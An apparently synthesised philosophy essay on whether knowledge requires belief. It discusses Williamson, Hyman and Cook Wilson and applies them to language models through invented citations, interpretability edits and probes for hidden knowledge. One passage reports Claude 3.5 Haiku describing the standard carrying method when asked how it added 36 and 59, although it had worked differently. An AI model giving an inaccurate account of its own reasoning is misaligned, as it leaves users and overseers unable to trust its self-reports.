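To rely on p is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, argues that this differs from thinking that p is extremely likely. Suppose Lottie has one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. She gives her ticket a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she does not rely on its losing, so she would not throw it away. If the ticket wins, she was not mistaken about anything, so she never believed outright that it would lose.

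It can be hard to tell from a single choice whether someone relies on p or only thinks it likely. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, describes two fans of the Boston Red Sox, the baseball team that won the World Series in 2004. Both can choose between a bet that pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year and a bet that pays $60 if the 2004 winners do. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees at once that the $60 bet cannot do worse. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005, decides that it was very probably 2004, and concludes that the $60 bet is probably better. Both choose the $60 bet, but only Sully relies on the Red Sox having won in 2004.

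People can also rely on something for a particular purpose without believing it. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although they know it is strictly false, because they believe it is a good enough approximation. Williamson says they do not fully treat it as known. If it turned out to be exactly true, they could not claim to have known it all along.

### Whether knowing still requires believing

The formula seems to make the entailment thesis easy to derive. Anyone who knows p treats p as if they knew it, and by the formula, treating p that way is believing it. The words "as if" do not imply that the person lacks knowledge, since someone who walks as if she were tired may really be tired.

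This derivation has a gap, because Williamson allows that someone might know p without treating it as people typically treat what they know. The driver, for example, knows that the bridge is closed and still drives towards it. We can say that he is still disposed to rely on what he read but the music has distracted him. But someone who knew p without being disposed to rely on it at all would be a counterexample to the thesis. Williamson thinks that the unconfident examinee is not one, because her reluctance to rely on her answer makes it as unclear whether she knows it as whether she believes it.

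In *Knowledge and belief*, Williamson (2015) develops his point about an examinee who has learned the wrong dates into an argument from two cases. Kerry once read a good history of China but has forgotten reading it. During a quiz, answers about Chinese history pop into her head, and she offers them as random guesses. They are all correct because they come from memory traces of the book. Terry's case is the same, except that his book was full of mistakes and his answers are all wrong.

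Suppose that Kerry unconsciously knows her answers. Terry's answers are false, so he cannot know them, and Williamson says that he must therefore unconsciously believe them. But Kerry is no less sincere than Terry, so she unconsciously believes her answers too. She is therefore not an example of knowledge without belief.

A critic can deny that Terry believes the stored misinformation. On the capacity-tendency account, Kerry can get the answers right and Terry cannot, but neither believes the answers, because neither uses them consistently. The argument will persuade only those who already think that stored misinformation is enough for belief.

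Williamson concludes only that the entailment thesis is "a good working hypothesis". If the thesis were false, that would support his view that knowledge can't be defined as belief plus further conditions. A clear counterexample would be a bigger problem for his account of belief, since he would have to explain why someone who knows p might fail to treat it as known.

### Mere belief as failed knowledge

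Williamson calls mere belief, belief that falls short of knowledge, "a kind of botched knowing". He compares believing with trying. Someone who tries to be popular may succeed, fail, or become popular by accident despite embarrassing efforts. To understand trying, we have to understand what it is to succeed. Similarly, perception and memory give us knowledge when they work as they should, and may give us mere belief when something goes wrong.

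We could take this comparison literally and say that believing something is attempting to know it. Weatherson leaves open a view on which belief is "something like attempted knowledge". The leap of faith is a problem for this view, because the woman has accepted that she does not know and may have stopped trying to find out. She still relies on there being a god, so Williamson's formula fits her better than the comparison with trying.

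"Belief aims at knowledge" can also mean that we should believe p only if we know p. Littlejohn (2018) lists several defenders of such rules in *Objectivism and subjectivism in epistemology*. One objection is that someone asked who they believe will win an election can properly say "the Republicans" without knowing that the Republicans will win. Williamson replies that the question calls only for a best guess, while the rule is about outright belief. *Assertion and belief without knowledge* rejects the general approach and offers accounts of belief and assertion that do not tie them to knowledge.

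The philosopher Alexander Bird applies the idea of failed knowledge to judgement, the act of making up one's mind. According to Bird (2007), in *Justified Judging*, a judgement that falls short of knowledge is justified if and only if the reason for the failure lies outside the subject's mental states. Put another way:

S's judgement is justified ⇔ S could have known, starting from the same mental states and forming the judgement in the same way

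Bird explains justification by way of knowledge, reversing the traditional analysis. On this account, if I read the time from a station clock that stopped an hour ago, my judgement is justified, because I would have known the time if the clock had been working. If I misread a working clock because I am not paying attention, my judgement is not justified.

### Unknowable beliefs and the charge of circularity

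People sometimes believe things that nobody could know. A schoolboy may believe that 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. Such cases are a problem for the view that believing p means treating p as one would if one knew p. On the standard theory of "would" statements, any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation is trivially true. So it is true that the boy's teacher, who denies that 91 is prime, would still deny it if she knew that it was prime. She therefore treats the claim as she would if she knew it, and the view wrongly implies that she believes it.

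Simon Wimmer's repair, which he restates in *Ways to Knowledge-First Believe* (2021), is to compare p with something that the person could know:

S believes p ⇔ for some knowable q, S treats p as S would treat q if S knew q

The boy uses "91 is prime" in his homework just as he uses "7 is prime", while his teacher does not use "91 is prime" that way. Williamson's fuller wording has a similar advantage, since he compares how someone treats p with how people treat the propositions they know.

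Wimmer now thinks that all these versions face another problem. The burglar who wrongly thinks that the diamond is under the bed relies on its being in the house, as he would if he knew it was in the house. But he would stop believing this if he found nothing under the bed, which he would not do if he knew. To decide whether he treats it as known, we have to say which similarities to knowing matter.

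If any similarity is enough, the definition counts too many people as believers. Joan, a meteorologist, assumes in a calculation that it is not raining, as she would if she knew it, but she does not believe it. If every similarity is required, the burglar has no belief about the diamond. If the relevant similarities are whichever ones make something a belief, the definition is circular. If we list them, for example by saying that the person must use p as a premise, the definition no longer needs knowledge, because we could just say that believing p is using p as a premise.

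John Hyman, who defends a similar account, accepts the circularity because he wants to show how knowledge and belief are connected without reducing one to the other. Williamson says he is proposing only a loose connection and that we should not expect an exact analysis. These replies weaken the claim to have defined belief. They leave the more modest claim that we understand why believers rely on what they believe by seeing that we normally rely on facts we know.

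### The older view that knowing is not believing

John Cook Wilson, who held Williamson's chair at Oxford from 1889 to 1915, also denied that knowledge can be broken down into parts, as did his pupil H. A. Prichard. But Cook Wilson went further than Williamson and wrote that someone who knows "does not believe at all what he knows". According to Prichard, knowing and believing differ in kind, as desiring and feeling do.

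Longworth (2024), in *Oxford Realism*, explains that Cook Wilson and Prichard had a narrow notion of belief. They thought that believing something means holding it true on evidence one recognises as inconclusive, whereas knowing it is like having a proof. Given these definitions, it is natural to say that nobody knows and believes the same thing. Many philosophers now use "belief" for any way of holding something true, and Longworth sees no reason to think that Cook Wilson or Prichard would have denied that knowing involves belief in this broader sense.

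The older view therefore does little to help someone argue that language models know things but may not believe them. Anyone who adopted it would still have to say that models hold things true. It also makes knowledge harder to get, because Prichard thought that anyone who knows something can tell by reflection that they know it. Williamson rejects both this and Prichard's claim that knowing rules out believing.

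Cook Wilson held that belief always involves awareness that one's evidence is inconclusive, so he had to explain how people make confident mistakes. Suppose I slap a stranger on the back because I take him for a friend. I do not know that he is my friend, but I have not noticed that my evidence is weak either. Cook Wilson says that I am "under an impression", meaning that I take something to be true without reflecting on it. A moment's reflection would have stopped me.

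### Interpreting a subject as knowing as much as possible

Knowledge may also help determine what someone's words and thoughts are about. Davidson held that we should interpret people charitably, so that their beliefs come out largely true. In 2007, Williamson proposed instead that we interpret them in the way that credits them with the most knowledge, a principle called knowledge maximisation.

He imagined a man who thinks he can read people's lives from their faces. The man looks at a stranger and forms many opinions about her, nearly all false. By coincidence, they are true of another woman, whom he has never met or heard of. If we only wanted to make his opinions true, we would say that "she" refers to the other woman. But he could not know anything about that woman in this way. He does know a little about the stranger, such as that she is in front of him, so knowledge maximisation correctly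 implies that he is talking about the stranger.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) adapt this principle to AI systems, but shift the focus to the knowledge of whoever interprets the output. If a bank's system labels an applicant called Maria Lopez a high risk, we should take the name to refer to the Maria Lopez whose records the system processed, because then the bank can learn something about her. This approach does not require the system to know anything, which is an advantage if we only want to understand its outputs, but it also means the approach cannot show that the system has knowledge or beliefs.

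In a later work, *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever do credit ChatGPT with knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) replies that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the outputs have no literal meaning that either version of the principle could be used to identify.

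### A real citation and an invented one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for two papers about knowledge. It cites Gettier's "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?", from 1963, and a nonexistent paper, "Assent and the Knower", which it says R. Halvorsen published in 1974.

The chatbot does not know that Halvorsen wrote the paper, because it is false. On Williamson's formula, whether it believes this depends on what else it is disposed to do with the claim. The following would count as treating it as known:

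- It uses the claim in further reasoning, for example by concluding that Halvorsen could have read Gettier.
- It gives the same answer in a new conversation when someone asks what Halvorsen published in 1974.
- When it can search a library, it tries to order the paper without first checking that it exists.
- It keeps the paper in a reading list after learning that a false reference would be costly.

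Printing the citation once shows very little. The high probability the model gave each word of the title doesn't help either, because it measures how likely the word was to come next, not how likely the paper is to exist. Even repeated use may be like Joan's use of an assumption, if the chatbot is only following what the conversation has already established. Tests should therefore include new conversations and tasks where a mistake would matter.

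Comparing how the chatbot uses the Gettier and Halvorsen citations can help show whether it believes that Halvorsen's paper exists. If the chatbot knows that Gettier's paper exists and relies on Halvorsen's in the same ways, it treats the existence of Halvorsen's paper as known, and so falsely believes that the paper exists. If it relies on Gettier's but checks or drops Halvorsen's, the invented citation looks more like a guess. Someone who doubts that the chatbot knows even that Gettier's paper exists can instead compare how it treats Halvorsen's with how people treat what they know.

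The two citations are comparable to Kerry's and Terry's answers if the chatbot's training text contained the false reference, since the chatbot would then be repeating misinformation, as Terry does. But it may instead have invented the reference by putting together a plausible name, title and date. In that case the two citations have different origins, and we cannot infer the chatbot's attitude to one from its attitude to the other.

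The origin of the reference also matters on Bird's account, if the chatbot makes judgements at all. Its judgement could be justified if it learned the reference from a normally reliable source that happened to be wrong, because the fault would then lie outside the chatbot. If it made the reference up, the fault lies in how it formed the judgement, and even if a paper by Halvorsen had existed, the chatbot would only have guessed correctly. On the view that belief is attempted knowledge, a made-up reference might not be a belief at all, since producing something that looks like a reference need not be an attempt to get one right.

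Cook Wilson would probably say that the chatbot was at most under an impression, since nothing suggests that it weighed its evidence and found it inconclusive. This seems to fit a chatbot that withdraws the citation as soon as someone asks whether the paper exists. But if it withdraws a citation of Gettier's paper, which is real, just as readily, it may only be deferring to the user.

If a real paper from 1974 resembles the one the chatbot invented but played no part in producing the output, knowledge maximisation favours saying that the citation refers to nothing. Taking it to refer to the real paper would make more of the output true, but the chatbot would not know anything about that paper, and the user would have no reliable way to learn about it from the chatbot. We can still credit the chatbot with knowing how philosophers format references, if it knows anything.

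Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that when ChatGPT produces falsehoods it is bullshitting, in the philosophical sense of speaking without concern for the truth, rather than lying or hallucinating. On their view, even the Gettier citation comes from a process indifferent to whether it is correct. Their view is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that consistently relies on real papers and checks doubtful ones, but it fits one that offers both citations with equal confidence and makes no further use of either. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, object to "bullshitting" as well as "hallucinating", and ask what we would lose by giving up such mental metaphors. We would lose very little if the chatbot prints a citation once and never uses it again. But if it plans a search around Halvorsen's paper and draws conclusions from the paper's date, saying that it believes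 the paper exists helps us predict what it will do next.

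## Knowledge as the ability to be guided by facts

Williamson treats knowing as a state of mind that nobody can define, whereas the philosopher John Hyman defines it as an ability. In *How Knowledge Works* (1999) and *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), Hyman argues that to know a fact is to be able to be guided by it. This means being able to act, refrain from acting, believe things or want things for the reason that the fact obtains. *Knowledge and evidence* (2006) compares the two theories and argues that Hyman's explains considerably more. His definition mentions neither belief nor consciousness, so it seems to let us ask what a language model knows without first deciding whether it believes anything.

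### The ability and its exercise

Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, quotes Hyman's most exact version of the definition, which amounts to this:

S knows that p ⇔ the fact that p can be S's reason for φ-ing

Here φ-ing is anything people can do, think or feel for a reason. If Nadia knows that the last train leaves at eleven, that fact can be her reason for leaving a party early, hoping that the speeches are short, or doubting that she will hear the band.

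Nadia still knows, while she is asleep, when the train leaves, because people keep abilities they are not using. They can keep an ability even when something prevents them from using it, as a pianist wearing mittens still has the ability to play the piano. Hyman could similarly say that Kate still knows the date while she panics.

Most abilities are abilities to do a particular thing, such as swim. On this view, *Knowledge as a Capacity* (Longworth, 2025) explains, knowledge is an "adverbial" capacity, an ability to do whatever one does in a certain way, namely in the light of a fact. So no single kind of behaviour shows that someone knows when the train leaves.

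Ryle is the main forerunner of this view, and his distinction between capacities and tendencies inspired the capacity-tendency account. He observed that saying that a skater keeps to the edge because he knows the ice is thin is quite a different sort of explanation from saying that he does so because he believes it. Anthony Kenny later described knowledge as an ability to adapt one's behaviour in indefinitely many ways in pursuit of one's goals, and Alan White described it as an ability to give the correct answer to a question. White's version seems too broad, because someone whose belief is true only by luck can also give the correct answer.

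### Facts as reasons

Hyman thinks our reasons for acting are usually facts, whereas many philosophers hold that they are our own beliefs and desires. *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (Buckareff, 2016), a review of Hyman's book, discusses the sentence "James went to church because it would please his mother". James's reason for going is that it would please her, not that he believes it would. If it would not have pleased her, the sentence would be false, and we would have to say that he went because he thought it would. Hyman also claims, controversially, that the original sentence implies that James knew it would please her.

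The claim applies to only one sense of "because". Suppose a skater called Edmund keeps to the edge of a pond because the middle has thawed. This could mean only that there is no ice in the middle to skate on, which doesn't require Edmund to know about the thaw. Longworth distinguishes this from the sense in which Edmund takes the thaw into account, and only that sense is supposed to require knowledge.

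Hyman's evidence comes from Gettier cases. On the day of the Wimbledon final, Henry sees McEnroe beat Connors on television. The cameras have failed and the channel is showing last year's match, but McEnroe happens to be winning this year's match too. Henry remembers that his brother has bet on McEnroe and concludes his brother has won £100. McEnroe is the champion, and Henry reasonably believes it, but this fact does not seem to be his reason for thinking his brother has won. If he found out about the recording, he could say "I thought he had won because I thought McEnroe was champion", but it would be wrong to say "I thought he had won because McEnroe was champion".

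Hyman can explain this easily. Henry does not know that McEnroe is champion, so he cannot treat that fact as a reason and can only act on his belief.

### When the fact causes the belief

In Henry's case, nothing connects McEnroe's victory with Henry's belief that McEnroe won. Hughes (2014) argues in *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That p?* that someone can act for the reason that p without knowing that p, if the fact that p is a cause of their belief. Cunningham defends the link between knowledge and acting for the reason that p in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, against this argument and a similar one by Dustin Locke.

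In Locke's example, aliens disguised as Edmund's mother have invaded his home, and any of them would tell him that the ice is safe. By luck he asks his real mother, who has inspected the pond and tells him that the ice is too thin, so he stays off it. Like the driver who passes the only real barn, Edmund seems too lucky to know. Yet Locke finds it obvious that Edmund stays off because the ice is too thin. Locke therefore proposes a different requirement, that the fact must help to explain why the person believes it. This requirement deals with Henry's case as well as Hyman's proposal does.

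Cunningham mentions the possible reply that Edmund does know, but does not rely on his knowledge. He instead doubts that the example is as clear as Locke thinks, because a fact can cause us to do something without being our reason for doing it, even if we think it is a good one. For example, someone invited to climb a cliff may refuse out of sheer nervousness. He may also think that feeling nervous is a good reason to refuse, but it does not follow that he refused for that reason. It is therefore less obvious whether the fact is Edmund's reason for what he does or only a cause of it.

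Locke's requirement is also incomplete. Suppose there are no aliens, and the thin ice cracks loudly. The noise annoys Edmund's mother, who has no idea where it came from and believes that the ice is thick. To spoil his afternoon, she tells him that it is thin. The thinness of the ice helps to explain his belief, but he does not seem to stay off the ice in the light of that fact, just as Henry does not draw his conclusion in the light of McEnroe's victory. This does not refute Locke, who says only what is necessary for acting on a fact, but it shows that he needs an account of the right kind of connection between the fact and the belief. Knowledge is an obvious candidate for that connection. The case of the aliens remains a difficulty for Hyman, though perhaps not a serious one, since philosophers disagree about whether people in such cases have knowledge.

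### Whether facts guide us only through beliefs

Someone might object that the thaw affects what Edmund does only because he believes that the ice has thawed, and that he would skate in the same way if this belief were false.

Hyman can accept that belief plays this part without accepting that knowledge is a kind of belief. Many abilities are exercised by means of something else. A bird uses its wings to fly, but its ability to fly is not a kind of wing. Campbell develops this reply by distinguishing an ability from what underwrites it. Her understanding of certain French words helps to underwrite her ability to speak basic French. In the same way, she argues, her belief that pangolins are endangered helps to underwrite her ability to treat this fact as a reason. One sign of this is that people who find out they did not know something usually say instead that they believed it.

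On this reply, knowledge is not a kind of belief, but knowing an ordinary fact still involves believing it, so the entailment thesis survives for such facts. Campbell thinks the thesis fails for our knowledge of what we are intentionally doing. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, she argues that this knowledge rests on intention. Suppose I leave my seat to buy a friend a drink, meet my housemate on the way to the bar, and absent-mindedly walk home with her. When my friend calls, I will say that I meant to go to the bar, not that I believed I was going there but was missing some information. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya would still say that such knowledge involves belief, because they think intentions are a kind of belief.

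The ability account does not settle whether knowledge requires belief, because it leaves open what the ability depends on. In a language model, it might depend on information in the network's weights that we hesitate to call a belief. A defender of the entailment thesis will answer that any stored information that lets a fact guide a system's behavior is already a thin belief.

### Whether the account already assumes knowledge

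Longworth objects to identifying knowledge with the ability to be guided by facts. A passenger who does not know that his train is not running cannot take this into account when he sets off for the station. His ignorance seems to explain why he cannot, and it would be strange to say that he is ignorant because he cannot take it into account. If knowing explains why we have the ability, the two are presumably different things.

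This is not decisive. We also say that a man cannot read a sign because he is blind, although blindness is just a general inability to see. The passenger's ignorance could likewise be a general inability that explains a particular one.

Longworth's other argument is more troublesome for Hyman. Henry's case suggests that nobody acts in the light of a fact without knowing it. Hyman also needs the claim that knowing a fact is the same as being able to act in the light of it, and Cook Wilson could accept the first claim but reject the second. Cook Wilson took the knowledge we retain when we are not thinking about it to be a capacity to apprehend a fact, which roughly means being consciously aware of it. Aristotle similarly compared knowledge to sight. Sight helps us to act, but it is a capacity to see things, not to act on what we see. On this view, knowledge makes facts available, and separate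 capacities allow us to act on them.

In people the two capacities nearly always go together, so Longworth does not try to decide between the two views, and admits that the question may seem a little scholastic. It matters much more for language models, because a system that could never be conscious could never know anything if Cook Wilson is right, but might know a great deal if Hyman is right.

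Williamson raises a different problem. My eyes are open, but I can close them, and I would then know that they were closed and could act for that reason. So I already seem able to act for the reason that my eyes are closed, although they are open and so I cannot know that they are closed. Hyman replies that a person can act for the reason that p only if p is true. Longworth thinks this reply may not be enough, because the same problem arises when p is true. If it is raining and I have not noticed, I could easily glance out of the window and then act for that reason, but I do not yet know that it is raining.

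The natural solution is to distinguish having an ability from being able to acquire it. For example, before a chatbot with internet search looks up tonight's trains, it can acquire the ability to plan around the timetable but does not yet have it. Once the search has added the times to the text it is working on, they can affect its plan without further enquiry.

### Changing Texas to California

For a fact to guide a language model, something inside the model must presumably represent the fact and affect what the model does when the fact is relevant. Researchers can now look for this directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt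 does not mention, or it might only have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin".

The researchers trained a second, easier-to-read network to imitate the model's internal steps. This let them divide the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Dallas activated features associated with Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". They also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the step through Texas was probably not the only thing producing the original answer.

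This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. It is less clear that the answer is guided by the fact that Dallas is in Texas, because the experiment changed only the model's representation, and Dallas was still in Texas when the model answered "Sacramento".

The same would be true of a person. If a blow to the head made Edmund think that the ice was thick, he would skate across the middle, but this would not show that the thin ice had never guided him. Guidance depends on why the representation matches the fact. The model presumably places Dallas in Texas because its training text did, and the text did so largely because its writers knew where Dallas was. If Dallas had been in Oklahoma, the text would have been different and the model would probably have learned something different, so the match is not an accident.

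A chatbot might invent a reference to a paper that happens to exist. If researchers changed the features that carried the invented title, the chatbot's later answers about the paper might change too. Internally, this would look just like the experiment with Texas, but the chatbot would be in Henry's position. Experiments of this kind can show that a representation controls an answer, but they cannot distinguish knowledge from a lucky match unless we also know how the representation got there.

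Hyman's account also requires that the fact be able to serve as the model's reason. Cunningham describes a chicken sexer, someone who sorts chicks by sex, who believes a chick is female because he unconsciously detects a scent. The scent causes his belief, but he does not believe it in the light of the scent. Perhaps the model's activity for Texas triggers "Austin" in the same way.

We could test this by checking whether the model adapts its use of the fact to the task, such as using the location of Dallas to decide which state's law applies to a lease or what time to call someone there. Asking the model for its reasons is less useful. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done so, it described the standard method of carrying the one. A model that passed many such tests would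 be doing much of what we mean by taking a fact into account.

### One cause behind many answers

Nadia's knowledge of the timetable shows itself in many ways, so a critic may wonder whether it is one ability or a loose collection of them. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) offers a way to ask this about a machine, adapting the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

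Tacit knowledge in this sense lies between two extremes. At one extreme, a program looks up an explicit statement in a database. At the other, a system's behaviour merely fits a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, for example, may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and equally fit one about the shape of the pupils, and its behaviour alone does not tell us which rule, if either, guides it. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

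- We can describe the system's inputs and outputs in terms of what they mean.
- Inputs with related meanings lead to their outputs through a common cause inside the system, which Davies calls causal systematicity.
- The inputs share some internal property that sends them through this common cause.

Causal systematicity is the most important condition. Imagine a network that correctly completes many sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. It might have memorised each sentence separately, or one internal structure might be responsible for all the answers. We can find out by intervening. If c is a common cause of the answers to questions q₁, …, qₙ about the tower, then

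changing c changes the answers to q₁, …, qₙ and leaves answers on other subjects alone

If the network has memorised the sentences separately, changing what produces one answer should leave the others as they were.

Davies himself thought that the neural networks of his time would fail the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share any exact internal property. Budding replies that current language models give words with similar meanings similar representations, and that this similarity is enough to send related inputs down the same path. This seems right, because the condition is meant to ensure that related inputs reach the common cause.

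Her main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers of the network. They then altered the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change generally held when questions about the tower's location were reworded, and it mostly did not affect unrelated answers.

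Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other subjects, and she concentrates on results from GPT-J, an early model. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not reliably show where a model stores a fact. A fact may be spread over several layers and could still be a common cause of many answers, so Hase's finding is more of a problem for locating tacit knowledge than for the claim that models have it.

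None of the three conditions requires truth, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to treat this as ordinary knowledge. After a successful edit, one internal structure makes the model say in many contexts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model then meets Davies's conditions for a falsehood as well as it did for the truth, but nobody can know that the tower is in Rome. Even if we add truth as a fourth condition, a model that makes up a correct answer and keeps using it could still pass. Budding uses "tacit knowledge" to explain how models behave, and deliberately leaves open whether they have knowledge in a stronger sense. Her account is best seen as describing what might underlie Hyman's ability in a machine, but the link to the fact still has to be established.

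### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim approach the question through the kind of task a system has learned to do. They attribute "instrumental knowledge" to language models, which gain it by using next-word generation as an instrument, and call the ordinary human kind, which draws on a world model, "worldly knowledge". They suggest that a language model could acquire some degree of worldly knowledge, depending on whether a world model would help with its tasks enough to justify the resources needed to build it.

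The edited Eiffel Tower example shows how this differs from Budding's account. Suppose the model now outputs "Rome" however we ask which city the tower is in, but its answers to visitors still place the tower beside the Seine. One internal structure may well control all the "Rome" answers, so the model could meet the condition of causal systematicity for that claim. But the model does not fit the claim into a coherent picture of where things are, as we would expect if it had much worldly knowledge of Paris and Rome.

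The ability to be guided by facts, as Hyman describes it, does not exactly match either worldly or instrumental knowledge. A driver who has only read a sign saying that a bridge is closed can turn back because it is closed, even if she has no idea where the river runs or how the other roads connect. So a fact can guide someone who has very little of the structure that worldly knowledge involves. But instrumental knowledge may not be enough for guidance, because a model could learn to produce "Austin" after a question about Dallas even if the fact that Dallas is in Texas played no part.

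## Models that hold an answer they do not give

Kate, the panicking examinee, writes the correct answer, "1603", but a language model can give a wrong answer, or say that it is unsure, while its internal states favour the right one. This makes it harder to argue that the model knows the answer. Radford could cite his examinee's correct answers as evidence that the examinee had retained an old lesson, but here the evidence has to come from the model's internal states.

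Hedged answers are the mildest case. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, allowed models to reply "unsure", then blocked that reply so that they had to give another answer. On questions about well-known subjects, the share that Llama-3-70B answered correctly rose from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent. The model could therefore have correctly answered some questions that it had left unanswered. However, some of the new correct answers may have been guesses, and the rise does not show how many.

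### Scoring right answers against wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, whichever answer it happens to give. For each question they collected many candidate answers, paired every correct one with every incorrect one, and gave each answer a score. The measure is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

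If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

They calculated K from two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if K is significantly higher on the internal score than on any external one.

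One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct and four incorrect ones, which makes eight correct-incorrect pairs.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model calls it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
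| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K = 8/8 = 1. When the model judges the answers itself, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K = 5/8 = 0.625. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, K falls to 3/8, because the model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761. In 1,000 attempts the model never generated "Volvo Buses", though it did generate "Volvo".

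A perfect K is compatible with considerable doubt. The probe gives its highest-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", less than a 50 per cent chance of being correct. If we treated the probe's scores as the model's own degrees of confidence, which is a large assumption, "Volvo Buses" would be the model's best guess. That might be enough for belief in Holguín's weak sense, but it would fall short of Baumann's threshold for knowledge, which is never below 50 per cent.

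### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess, unlike capital cities, of which there are only about 200. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

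K was higher on the internal score than on any external one for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative difference was 40 per cent (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50), but it varied from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2 per cent under a stricter count, which includes only questions where the model never gave a correct answer in any wording and had less than a 1 per cent probability of generating the standard one. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

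### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

A probe learns from examples that people or other models have marked as correct or incorrect, so it might learn the facts from those examples. K would then measure what the probe knows rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by testing the probe on facts that were not in its training examples, so it could not have learned from those examples who makes the B58.

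It could still have learned a shortcut. In the Volvo example, both correct answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that favoured repeated words would also have scored 1. Questions about spouses and authors rarely have such an easy clue.

Another possible shortcut for the probe is to recognise which questions are easy for the model. K rules this out because it compares only answers to the same question. The researchers also trained the probe on questions that the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each. Comparing answers to the same question matters because, according to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states early in a model's reasoning add little to question difficulty as a predictor of whether the model will be right. They still help to separate a correct answer from an incorrect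 one to the same question.

A further control is to train a probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used such probes to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Another model's states generally worked about as well as the model's own, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of factual questions. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. Much of a probe's success can therefore come from information about the question that any similar model would have. This does not show that the first model lacks knowledge, since two models can know the same fact, just as two students can.

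We can also check whether the probe responds to the evidence or only to the wording. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, counts a model as encoding an answer only if the probe's output reverses when a small change to the question reverses the right answer. Two dummy probes must also do no better than chance. For remembered facts, an equivalent test would edit the fact in the network, as Meng and colleagues did with the Eiffel Tower, and check whether the probe's ranking changes.

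Even a probe that passes these tests may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on a learned association. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he worked there and wrongly say that he was born there. The researchers tested methods for detecting false answers, scoring each by the probability that it rated a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, the methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 when the false answers did not rest on a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when they did. A probe may therefore be least reliable when a model is confidently wrong.

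### Whether the answer was hidden at all

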